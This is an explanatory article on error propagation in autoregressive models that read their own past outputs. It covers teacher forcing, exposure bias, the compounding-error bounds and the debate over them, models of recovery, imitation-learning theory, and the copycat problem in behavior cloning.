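# Error propagation when models condition on their own past outputs

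## What happens when a model reads its own earlier output?

An autoregressive model produces a sequence one element at a time, and each element depends on the ones before it. The elements can be words, slices of audio, video frames or steering commands. A large language model, the most familiar example, picks a token (a word or a piece of one), appends it to the text, then reads the longer text to pick the next token. The earlier elements that the model reads at each step are called its history.

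During training, the history a model conditions on nearly always comes from recorded data, so it is correct. In use, the model generates the history itself, and every later step conditions on any mistakes it contains. If those mistakes make further mistakes more likely, the result is an error cascade. The problem occurs in translation, speech synthesis, video generation, driving and robotics. It involves one model extending one sequence, unlike the degradation that can occur when developers train new models on the outputs of older ones.

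### Training on correct histories

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of any sequence into one factor per element. For an output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ and an input $x$, such as a sentence to translate or a picture to caption,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

This is exact for any distribution. The model's job is to estimate each factor. Training usually means adjusting the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded sequences as probable as possible, or equivalently to minimise the negative log-probability

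$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x),$$

averaged over the data. Every $y$ in this expression comes from the data, including the ones to the right of the bar. Suppose the recorded sentence is "the cat sat down", and after "the" the model puts most of its probability on "dog". The loss penalises the low probability of "cat". Then training moves to the next position with "the cat" as the history, and "dog" leaves no trace.

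This procedure is called teacher forcing. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, points out that it follows directly from the chain rule and the choice to maximise likelihood. Computing the log-probability of a recorded sequence requires conditioning each token on the recorded tokens before it.

Teacher forcing is also fast. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that a recurrent network, the older design for sequence models, must work through a sequence in order because it carries a running summary from each step to the next. A transformer, which most current language models use, reads the earlier tokens directly at every position, with a mask hiding the later ones. Since the whole true sequence is available in advance, a transformer can compute all $T$ predictions and their losses in one parallel pass. If the model had to generate the history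 itself, it could not compute position 500 until it had finished the 499 positions before it.

Teacher forcing, which gives the model a correct history during training, also makes training more stable. An untrained model's outputs are close to random, so it learns little from a history made of them. *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) credits teacher forcing with helping the part of the system that writes the transcript to learn quickly at the start, but notes that it introduces a mismatch with later use. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) trained an image-captioning network that always read its own samples. It scored 11.2 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with reference captions in runs of up to four words, while the same network with teacher forcing scored 28.8. On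 a second task, writing out the grammatical structure of sentences, the network that always read its own samples often produced invalid trees. Part of this failure may come from the targets, because the network still had to predict the next word of the reference caption even when its own history had diverged from that caption.

*Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (Hess, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) describes a further difficulty for recurrent networks in chaotic systems. Trajectories in these systems diverge exponentially, which makes the gradients used to adjust the network during training explode. Feeding in recorded values pulls the network back towards the true trajectory before the gap gets large.

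### Free running and exposure bias

After training, the model no longer has the true sequence to condition on. It starts from a prompt or a start symbol, draws $\hat{y}_1$ from its predicted distribution, appends it, draws $\hat{y}_2$ given $\hat{y}_1$, and so on. This procedure is called free running. The model learned $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$ but now computes $p_\theta(y_t \mid \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{t-1}, x)$, which is the same formula applied to a history it generated itself.

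Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, make the difference precise. Let $d^{\,t}_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of histories that the data contain at step $t$, and $d^{\,t}_{\text{model}}$ the distribution of histories that the model writes for itself by step $t$. Let $\ell(h)$ be the model's expected error on the next element after history $h$. Teacher forcing minimises

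$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d^{\,t}_{\text{data}}}\left[\ell(h)\right], \qquad \text{but free running incurs} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d^{\,t}_{\text{model}}}\left[\ell(h)\right].$$

Exposure bias is the mismatch between $d_{\text{data}}$ and $d_{\text{model}}$. Arora and colleagues set $\ell$ to the average of $\log\left[o(y \mid h) / p_\theta(y \mid h)\right]$ over next elements $y$ drawn from an oracle $o$, the ideal source that generated the data. This error is zero when the model matches the oracle. Over the data's own histories, it differs from the ordinary training loss only by a constant, so minimising either one yields the same model. The definition requires an oracle that is defined even for histories that the data never contain. Such an oracle is easy to picture in driving, where a person can take the wheel from any position on the road, but much harder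 to picture for text.

The distribution $d_{\text{model}}$ depends on the rule for choosing tokens as well as the model's parameters. A perfect model that samples from its predicted probabilities would produce histories with the same distribution as the data. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the same model would never produce the less common sequences, so its histories would not match the data distribution.

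Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, is a rescaled average of the per-step error on held-out recorded text. It evaluates the model only on histories from $d_{\text{data}}$, so it does not measure these effects. Two models with equal perplexity can behave quite differently on histories they generated themselves.

The same formulas apply to machines that act. Behavior cloning trains a model by supervised learning to predict what an expert, such as a driver, did in each recorded situation. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is behavior cloning with a particular loss. The history is the situation, the next token is the action, and appending the token changes the situation. In driving, physics determines how an action changes the situation. Results from robotics are therefore relevant to text generation, and vice versa.

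None of this establishes that the mismatch does much harm. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) separate two claims that are often confused, that self-written histories make a model's output worse in general and that the damage grows along the sequence. Either could be true without much support for the other, since a model's output might get worse by a small, constant amount when it reads its own text. The term "exposure bias" is clearest when it refers only to the mismatch, which exists in almost any model trained this way, and the harm is treated as something to measure.

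### How the problem got its name

The term "teacher forcing" goes back to Williams and Zipser's *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989). They defined it as replacing a unit's actual output with the teacher's signal, where one exists, in later computation. They described the technique as already in frequent use, and the concern at the time was getting recurrent networks to learn at all.

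Concern about the mismatch between training and use came from research on sequential decisions. Daumé and colleagues (2009) proposed SEARN, an algorithm that trains a model on the consequences of its own predictions. Ross and colleagues (2011) developed a similar idea for imitation learning, which includes behavior cloning.

In June 2015, Bengio and colleagues described the discrepancy between training and generation in recurrent networks that generate text. They warned that it could amplify early mistakes and proposed scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own predictions into its training histories. In November, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, because training exposes the model to recorded data and never to its own predictions. A year later, *Professor Forcing* (2016) compared a network's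 teacher-forcing mode with its free-running mode and proposed training that would make the two indistinguishable, including in the network's internal dynamics.

### A language with two letters

Suppose half the training strings are ABABAB… and the other half are BABABA…. The first letter is equally likely to be A or B and determines the rest, so the lowest possible loss is $\log 2$ per string, all of it from the first letter. The history "AA" never occurs, so its weight in $d_{\text{data}}$ is zero and the loss does not constrain what the model predicts after it.

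Many rules reach this minimum loss. The table lists three and shows the output each produces if the model makes one mistake, writing A instead of B as the second letter.

| Rule for the next letter | String after the slip |
| --- | --- |
| Write the opposite of the last letter | AABABABA |
| Repeat the first letter at odd positions, write the other letter at even ones | AAABABAB |
| Open with two different letters, then copy the letter two places back | AAAAAAAA |

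The three rules agree on every string in the training data, so more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. After one error, two of the rules return to alternation and the third never does. Which rule a real network learns depends on its architecture, starting parameters and training algorithm.

A language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so a long enough run of sampling will eventually produce a bad one. After it does, the probabilities of A and B must still sum to 1, so the model cannot represent "AA" as an impossible history. Researchers call the distortions from this step-by-step normalisation label bias and treat them as a separate problem from exposure bias. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) discusses both.

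The table also shows that the error count depends heavily on how errors are counted. The first rule's output differs from the intended string ABABABAB at every letter from the second onwards, but it has only one pair of neighbouring letters that fail to alternate. The second rule's output has one wrong letter and two such pairs.

Real training data are messier than this, which helps. People make typos, restart sentences and correct themselves in writing, so a large text corpus contains plenty of mistakes followed by sensible continuations. How closely a model's own mistakes resemble the ones in its training data has to be measured, and it probably differs a lot between models trained on web text and models trained on a few hours of clean driving.

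### Three routes from one error to failure

"Errors accumulate" is a loose phrase that covers at least three mechanisms. They call for different remedies.

The error may be impossible to undo, because an autoregressive model only appends. As Bengio and colleagues remark, later samples cannot influence earlier ones. If a captioning model starts its caption for a picture of two dogs with "Three", no continuation will make the caption right, even if an ideal predictor takes over from the next word. The test for this route is to hand the sequence to an expert right after the error and measure how much damage remains. Beam search gives some protection by keeping several candidate sequences alive and committing to one later, but it can keep only a few. Severity varies greatly between settings. A language model that writes out its working can add that the last line was wrong and carry on from there,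 while a robot that has dropped a glass cannot recover this way.

The history may be unfamiliar to the model, as in the "AA" case. Arora and colleagues describe a loop in which a poor token makes the context unlike anything in training, the model predicts badly from that context, and the next poor token takes the context further from the training data. The errors arise because $\ell(h)$ is large for unfamiliar histories. An expert could continue well from the same history, but the model never learned how. Whether the errors keep growing or die out depends on how the model generalises, as it did for the rules in the table.

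A model may also rely too much on its history, the words that come before the one it is predicting. In training the history was always correct, so the model lowered its loss by relying on it heavily. Suppose a transcription model must choose between two words that are equally likely beforehand. The audio favours the first by 9 to 1. The history favours the second by 99 to 1, because in training a history of that kind pointed to the right word 99 times in 100. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the word, the model should favour the second word by 11 to 1. But when the history is the model's own output, it might point to the right word only 80 times in 100, or 4 to 1. The correct odds would then be 9 to 4 for the first word, but the model still weighs the history as it learned to in training, so it chooses the second, less likely word.

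Excessive reliance differs from unfamiliarity in that it can cause errors even when nothing in the history looks odd. A fluent, ordinary sentence that happens to be false is enough. Schmidt argues that past words matter less in tasks like translation, where the model can consult the source sentence, but this is true only to the extent that the model has learned to consult it. He also describes an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2016) in which text generators were given a compact code for the sentence to produce. With the true history always available in training, the generators learned to ignore the code and behaved like plain language models. Some researchers blame overly powerful generators for this, although Schmidt observes that the proposed fixes often also replace the true history in training. In driving and robotics, a controller that relies too heavily on its history can simply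 repeat its previous action.

Errors often spread by more than one of these routes at once. The captioning model that wrote "Three" cannot revise the word, and if it relies on that word more than on the picture, it may go on to describe a third dog that isn't there.

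## How fast can errors accumulate over a sequence?

The simplest model of accumulation has one number in it, the probability $p$ that a step is right. If errors at different steps are independent and a single one ruins the sequence, the probability of getting through $n$ steps is $p^n$. Setting $p^n = s$ and solving for $n$ gives the length at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

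For $p = 0.99$ and $s = 0.5$ this comes to about 69 steps, and for $p = 0.999$ to about 693. When the error rate $e = 1 - p$ is small, $\ln p$ is close to $-e$, so the length at 50% reliability is roughly $0.69/e$. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length. Requiring 90% reliability instead of 50% divides the length by about 6.6.

| Steps that are correct | Length at 50% success | Length at 90% success |
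| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that this formula, usually cited as bad news, also means that small gains in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Suppose the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success starts at one and keeps doubling. After $k$ doublings, the step accuracy is $2^{-1/2^k}$. The tenth doubling, from 512 steps to 1,024, raises step accuracy only from 99.86% to 99.93%, a change that would barely show on a benchmark of short questions.

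An accuracy rate can't be interpreted without knowing whether it is per token or per sentence. A 500-token answer with 99% accuracy per token has a 0.7% chance of containing no errors. If the same answer has ten sentences and the 99% is per sentence, the chance is 90%.

### Are autoregressive models doomed?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, began using this arithmetic to argue against language models in 2023. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) defined $e$ as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of length $n$ is correct is then $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposed a system that plans by predicting the consequences of possible actions in an abstract representation.

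According to Sinha and colleagues, the formula assumes that the error rate is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never recovers from an error. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). A slide from September 2025 states the independence assumption next to the formula, as PPC Land reports in *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

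Independence actually matters less than constancy. By the chain rule, the probability of a flawless sequence is exactly

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the probability of an error at step $t$ given that every earlier step was right. This is true however the errors depend on one another. The product shrinks exponentially if $e_t$ stays above some fixed floor, and it may not. Suppose that only 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer involve a real choice, such as which method to use or which number to copy. If the model errs on 1% of those and almost never elsewhere, the whole answer is right about 61% of the time. Applying the 1% rate to all 1,000 tokens would give 0.004%.

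Differences between tasks have a similar effect. If a model never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is 1%, so the formula predicts a success rate of 50% at 69 steps and 0.1% at 693. The actual success rates are 62% and 50%.

Whether recovery is possible depends on what counts as an error. If leaving the set of correct answers means that no continuation could lead to a correct answer, recovery is impossible by definition, but $e$ is then only the rate of fatal errors, which could be far below the rate of ordinary slips. Few tokens are fatal when a grader looks only at the final answer and the model can write out its working. If the model slips on 1% of steps and one slip in a hundred is fatal, the chance of avoiding a fatal error falls to 50% after about 6,900 steps, compared with 69 if every slip were fatal.

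In a discussion reproduced in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one participant makes the same point more simply, observing that a model reasoning in an "inner monologue" can write a wrong answer, revise it and end up with a correct one. The probability of error rises and then falls, which LeCun's formula does not allow.

Another participant defends a version of LeCun's conclusion that does not depend on $(1-e)^n$. If a model's next-token probabilities differ slightly from those of human writers at every step, the differences add up. A long text from the model is then exponentially less probable as human writing than a human text of the same length. On this view, a model that generates a long enough text always ends up conditioning on text that is unfamiliar to it, and fixing this would take an enormous collection of model mistakes with their corrections.

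The post's author answers that exponential gaps of this kind appear whenever one compares the joint probabilities of long sequences, and that what matters is whether each next step makes sense. This seems right but incomplete. With enough pages, a statistician could detect a model that uses the word "however" slightly too often, even if every page were accurate. But the answer doesn't resolve the worry about unfamiliar histories, and no formula in the exchange establishes how much harm they do.

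Models can now handle much longer sequences than before. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running total as words came in. In 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning enabled completed more than 2,100 steps, followed by Claude-4 Sonnet with 432. A model that could not recover from errors would need an error rate of about 0.033% per step to have a 50% chance of still being correct after 2,100 steps.

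For more realistic work, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of task agents complete half the time, measured by how long it would take a person, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that pace continued until late 2026, the length would have doubled about twelve times, growing by a factor of roughly 4,000. Some agent tests now run past 20 million tokens. If every wrong token were fatal, an error rate of one in a million would leave a run of that length about one chance in 500 million of succeeding. In practice such runs sometimes fail, and every model had some that derailed in the simulated vending business that the paper describes.

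Either a lower fatal error rate or better recovery could explain the trend, and the trend alone cannot show which occurred. But the claim that the problem is "not fixable" is true only if $e$ has a floor that better training cannot lower, and LeCun's formula gives no reason to expect one. A factor of 4,000 is strong evidence that any such floor is far below the 2019 value of $e$.

### The quadratic bound

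All-or-nothing success is a harsh measure for many tasks. Under $p^n$, a car that drifts out of its lane near the end of a trip fails just as much as one that leaves the road at the start, even though the first car did better. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, instead analyzed the total cost of behavior cloning and showed that it can grow with the square of the sequence length.

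Suppose an imitator acts for $T$ steps. Let $e_t$ be the probability that it disagrees with the expert at step $t$, measured in the situations the expert gets into, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over the sequence. Each step has a loss between 0 and 1.

Until its first disagreement, the imitator has done everything the expert would have done, so it faces the expert's situations. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$. After that the imitator may be somewhere the training data never went. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert, and there are $T - t + 1$ of those, counting the current one. Writing $J$ for expected total cost,

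$$J(\text{imitator}) - J(\text{expert}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2 e.$$

With $T = 100$ and $e = 0.001$, the expected number of bad steps would be 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. The bound is 10, a hundred times more. It is somewhat loose when the error rate is constant, because an error halfway through can affect only the remaining half of the sequence. If errors are independent and there is no recovery, the average is 4.9 bad steps. About 90% of runs contain no errors, and the others average around 51 bad steps. Doubling $T$ to 200 raises the overall average to 18.8, nearly four times as much.

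In the same process, the share of runs still on track, $p^n$, falls exponentially while the expected number of bad steps rises quadratically. The quadratic growth lasts only while $Te$ is small, because a run of $T$ steps can't have more than $T$ bad ones. At $e = 0.001$, the bound $T^2e$ becomes useless at 1,000 steps, where it equals the total number of steps.

Nobody can improve the exponent without further assumptions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the expected number of mistakes is

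$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

For small $e$, this count grows in proportion to $T^2 e$, and it equals 4.7 when $T = 100$ and $e = 0.001$. The alternating strings of the previous section produce exactly this count. Suppose a model is given the first letter and writes $T$ more by the rule "write the opposite of the last letter", breaking the rule at each letter with probability $e$. After one slip, every letter is wrong until the next slip, which makes the letters correct again. In the long run, half of the letters are wrong, even if the model breaks its rule only one time in a thousand.

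Arora and colleagues extended the result to language models. They bounded the extra loss in free running between $Te$, which corresponds to no accumulation, and $T^2 e$, where $e$ is now the average per-step loss on recorded histories. For a 500-token passage the two bounds differ by a factor of 500, so the actual rate of accumulation mostly has to be measured. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger algorithm, which collects corrections on the states the imitator itself reaches, reduces the growth to linear when an expert could recover quickly from the imitator's mistakes.

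### Adding recovery

Neither $p^n$ nor the worst case of the quadratic bound allows for recovery from an error. The smallest model that does has two states, in which the history is either clean or contaminated by an error that still affects the output. At each step a clean history becomes contaminated with probability $a$, and a contaminated one becomes clean with probability $r$. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a chain of this kind as the alternative to LeCun's formula and suggests fitting both to measured curves of success against length.

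Let $c_t$ be the probability of contamination after $t$ steps. Then

$$c_{t+1} = (1-r)\,c_t + a\,(1-c_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_t = \frac{a}{a+r}\left[1-(1-a-r)^t\right]$$

for a sequence that starts clean. As long as $a + r$ lies between 0 and 1, the term in brackets climbs towards 1 and the contaminated share settles at $a/(a+r)$. With $r = 0$ the formula reduces to $c_t = 1-(1-a)^t$, and the probability of being clean after $n$ steps is $(1-a)^n$, which is $p^n$ again.

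The table shows what recovery does when $a = 0.01$.

| Recovery rate $r$ | Average length of a contaminated stretch | Long-run contaminated share | Contaminated steps in the first 100 | Contaminated steps in the first 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 4.8% | 4.6 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 50% | 29 | 476 |
| 0 | no end | 100% | 37 | 901 |

A model that recovers within about five steps has a roughly constant share of bad steps, so its total error grows linearly with sequence length. The ratio of the entry rate $a$ to the recovery rate $r$ determines that share. Halving $a$ therefore has the same long-run effect as doubling $r$, which is one reason to train models to recover.

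Recovery does not change the probability of a flawless sequence, however. In every row of the table, 37% of runs get through the first 100 steps without contamination. Recovery does raise the probability that a run is clean when it ends, which after 1,000 steps is 95% for $r = 0.2$ and essentially zero for $r = 0$. So LeCun's formula describes tasks in which steps cannot be revised, like a chess game or a bank transfer, much better than it describes tasks in which only the final state matters.

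Short tests cannot distinguish these cases very well. Early on, $c_t$ is close to $at$ whatever the recovery rate, so the total number of contaminated steps grows quadratically at first and becomes roughly linear only after about $1/(a+r)$ steps. Over the first 20 steps, the total is 1.9 with $r = 0.01$ and 2.0 with $r = 0$. Detecting that difference would require a very large sample, but by step 1,000 the total is nearly twice as high with $r = 0$ as with $r = 0.01$.

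A contaminated history doesn't necessarily make every later output wrong. Suppose the error rate is 1% with a clean history and 10% with a contaminated one. The long-run error rate is then 1.4% if $r = 0.2$, which a user might not notice, and 5.5% if $r = 0.01$. The chain also uses the same recovery probability at every step, which is probably too optimistic. If an error goes unnoticed for fifty steps, many later sentences may depend on it, and $r$ would then fall as the contamination ages.

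There is some evidence of very low recovery in agents, but it comes only from failed runs. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 such runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language models work on a task together. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, and no response removed it. Because the sample excluded runs that recovered and succeeded, the study cannot give a value for $r$ in agents generally.

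Outside help can raise $r$ or lower $a$. Miranda focuses mainly on systems with a verifier, a program that checks each step and lets the model go back and try again. One example is the type-checker of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. If a step is wrong with probability 0.1, attempts are independent and the verifier catches every error, allowing three attempts reduces the failure rate per step to 0.001. Over 500 steps, that raises the success rate from practically zero to 61%. Real gains would be smaller because repeated attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes. Also, checking that a step is legal does not establish that it is useful.

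### What training can guarantee

So far we have taken the error rate as given. Results in learning theory on how it changes as sequences get longer range from no deterioration to exponential growth, depending on the assumptions.

Foster and colleagues proved the most favourable result in 2024. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it for text. Suppose training picks the most likely model from a finite class $\Pi$, using $N$ complete sequences drawn independently from the true distribution $P^*$, and suppose that $P^*$ itself belongs to the class. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned distribution $\hat{P}$ satisfies

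$$D^2(\hat{P}, P^*) \;\le\; \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $D$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions over whole sequences differ. If a grader scores sequences between 0 and 1, the average score of the model's output is at most $D$ below that of the true source. The bound does not depend on the sequence length $T$. With a million candidate models, 100,000 training sequences and 95% confidence, the model's average score is at most 0.018 below the source's, for sequences of ten tokens as well as ten thousand.

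This result is consistent with the quadratic bound, which holds the per-step error fixed as $T$ grows. The theorem instead fixes the number of training sequences. Longer sequences supply more predictions to learn from, so the per-step error can shrink as $T$ grows. This requires the steps to share parameters. If each position had its own, the class $\Pi$ would grow with the length, and the bound would again depend on $T$ through $\ln|\Pi|$. The result applies to sampling from the learned distribution, not to greedy decoding.

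The result's least plausible assumption for language is that the model class contains the true distribution, since no model of practical size can exactly represent the distribution of all text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that the error again depends on sequence length $T$. They constructed cases in which the best model in the class has squared distance $\eta^2$ from the truth, but next-token training picks one whose squared distance is of order $T\eta^2$ until it reaches a constant. With $\eta^2 = 0.0001$ and 1,000 tokens, training returns a model with a squared distance of around 0.1, ignoring constants, even though the class contains one with a squared distance of 0.0001.

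Rohatgi and colleagues also showed that the training data contain enough information to avoid the factor of $T$, because a known statistical estimator gets within a constant factor of the best model. But that estimator requires an optimisation that is impractical at any real scale. Training with plain log loss can do arbitrarily badly when a model gives almost no probability to something that occurs, and a smoothed version of the loss fixes this. However, any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token still incurs a factor of order $T$ in the worst case, including the objectives used when a model trains on its own outputs with an expert's corrections. For a simplified class of models with fixed features, they showed under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better.

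These are worst cases, and the amplification is linear in the squared distance, which is far from exponential. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) defines a structural condition under which efficient imitation algorithms avoid quadratic compounding even when no policy in the class matches the expert.

Errors do grow exponentially in some problems with continuous actions. The quadratic bound and the theorem of Foster and colleagues both depend on the imitator matching the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is reasonable for tokens. But a steering angle is a real number, and an imitator that predicts 2.3001 degrees when the expert chose 2.3 has not matched it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which an imitator learns a smooth function to within $1/N$ from $N$ samples but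 still has an exact-match error of 100%, so $e = 1$ and the bound $T^2 e$ is useless.

The total error then depends on how a small deviation develops. Suppose the deviation $x$ follows $x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + 0.001$, where 0.001 is the imitator's new error at each step. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the deviation levels off at 0.02. With $\lambda = 1$, it reaches 0.1 after 100 steps, and with $\lambda = 1.05$, it reaches 2.6 in the same number of steps and keeps accelerating. A factor below 1 has the same role as recovery in the two-state chain.

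One might hope to be safe in a system that damps disturbances by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that this is not enough. In their construction, disturbances die out exponentially both when nobody touches the controls and when the expert does, and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. Even so, for any algorithm that learns a simple policy from recorded demonstrations, some case in the family produces an error in operation of at least a constant times

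$$\min\left\{1.05^{T}\,\eta_N,\; c\right\},$$

where $\eta_N$ is the scale of the error achievable on the expert's own data from $N$ demonstrations and $c$ is a cap that depends on how smooth the learned policy is. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

The proof uses two possible worlds, each with an expert whose controls stabilise that world but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would not imitate either expert. A learner that imitates well therefore risks applying the controls for the wrong world, which would make its small deviations grow.

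Several conditions must hold together. The learner does not know how the world responds to its actions, and it cannot practise in the world or consult the expert again. A "simple" policy is a smooth function of the current state alone, with any added randomness the same everywhere. If the system can be unstable when left alone, exponential error growth is unavoidable for any policy learned only from demonstrations. If the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, plain behavior cloning avoids exponential growth, even in systems that would be unstable without the expert.

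More complicated policies can also avoid the lower bound. In simulations on their hard system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors compounded badly for an ordinary network trained on squared error. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better. Action chunking, which means committing to four or eight actions at a time without looking at the state in between, improved the diffusion policy further. In a system that is stable on its own, each unobserved stretch gives disturbances time to die down before the policy can react to them and make them worse. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), studies chunking together with demonstrations that deliberately explore more of the space around the expert's path.

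## Why do models copy their history instead of reading the situation?

A history can mislead a model even when it looks ordinary. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. The recorded driver brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates. A policy that repeats the previous action, whatever the camera shows, predicts the driver correctly in every frame but one. If the wait lasts 30 seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second, that is one error in 300. But when this policy drives the car, the previous action is its own, so it keeps braking after the light turns green and never moves off.

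This copycat problem can arise even when the policy has no record of its earlier actions, because a network can infer which pedal the driver pressed from the change in the car's motion between two camera frames. Wen and colleagues proposed that the problem arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the inputs. Driving and robotics usually meet both conditions. A faster camera strengthens the correlation. If the driver changes pedals once every 30 seconds, copying the previous action at 50 frames a second would be wrong only once in 1,500 frames. History dropout, which hides past inputs at random during training, makes past actions harder to recover.

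Strictly speaking, the training loss does not favour copying at the traffic light. A policy that read the light perfectly would make no errors at all. The trouble is that reading the light is hard to learn and copying is easy. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, express this as an inequality. Let $\epsilon$ be the fraction of frames in which the expert's past actions fail to predict the next one, and suppose that copying costs 1 in each of those frames and nothing elsewhere. Let $L_{\text{good}}$ be the training loss of the policy that would actually drive best, among those the network can represent. Training then prefers copying whenever

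$$L_{\text{good}} > \epsilon.$$

If the action changes in 1% of frames and the good driver's action differs from the recorded one in 3%, copying has the lower loss. Those differences may be harmless, such as braking a moment early, while the 1% contains nearly every decision that matters. Wen and colleagues concede that the argument is not rigorous, because some other policy might both drive better and have a lower loss than copying. One example is a policy that copies by default but responds to the light, and real networks probably fall somewhere between that and pure copying.

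### Detecting a copycat

The 2020 experiments used six simulated robots, including a hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Each clone saw the two latest sets of joint positions but no velocities, so it needed the history to work out how it was moving. Wen and colleagues then trained a small second network to predict each action from only the nine actions before it, once on the expert's runs and once on the clone's. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, whereas a faithful clone's would be about equally hard. The table gives the mean squared errors of these predictions for four of the tasks, and the share of the expert's reward that the clone earned.

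| Simulated robot | Prediction error, expert | Prediction error, clone | Ratio | Clone's reward as share of expert's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 0.098 | 0.030 | 3.3 | 61% |
| Walker2d | 0.025 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 24% |
| Hopper | 0.0086 | 0.0011 | 8.0 | 16% |
| Humanoid | 0.69 | 0.018 | 38 | 11% |

In all six tasks, the more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. One walker kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

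Six tasks can't establish much about cause and effect. A robot that has fallen over and lies still is also easy to predict, so failure could cause predictability as well as result from it. Wen and colleagues got better evidence by changing how the policies were trained. They added a penalty that removes information about the previous action unless the next action shares it, and they limited how much information passes through the network. The resulting policies were less predictable and earned more reward in all six tasks. The walker's reward rose from 592 to 1,296.

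The 2021 experiments measured errors on individual frames in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. A policy given several frames had larger errors than a policy given only the current frame where the expert's action changed, and smaller errors everywhere else. Copying would produce this pattern, which is hard to explain by general weakness in the network.

### Better predictions, worse driving

Researchers have long reported that giving an imitator more history can make it act worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reproduces a driving experiment by Wang and others set in the game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks had the same architecture, but only one received the car's past positions. The network with past positions had better perplexity on held-out recordings, 0.834 against 0.989, but it drove worse. It covered a distance of 145 against 269,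 needed more than twice as many interventions and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) defines the copycat problem as low loss on both training data and held-out recordings, combined with poor performance when the policy is in control. Held-out recordings still contain the expert's history, so copying also gives low loss on them. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and badly on new recordings.

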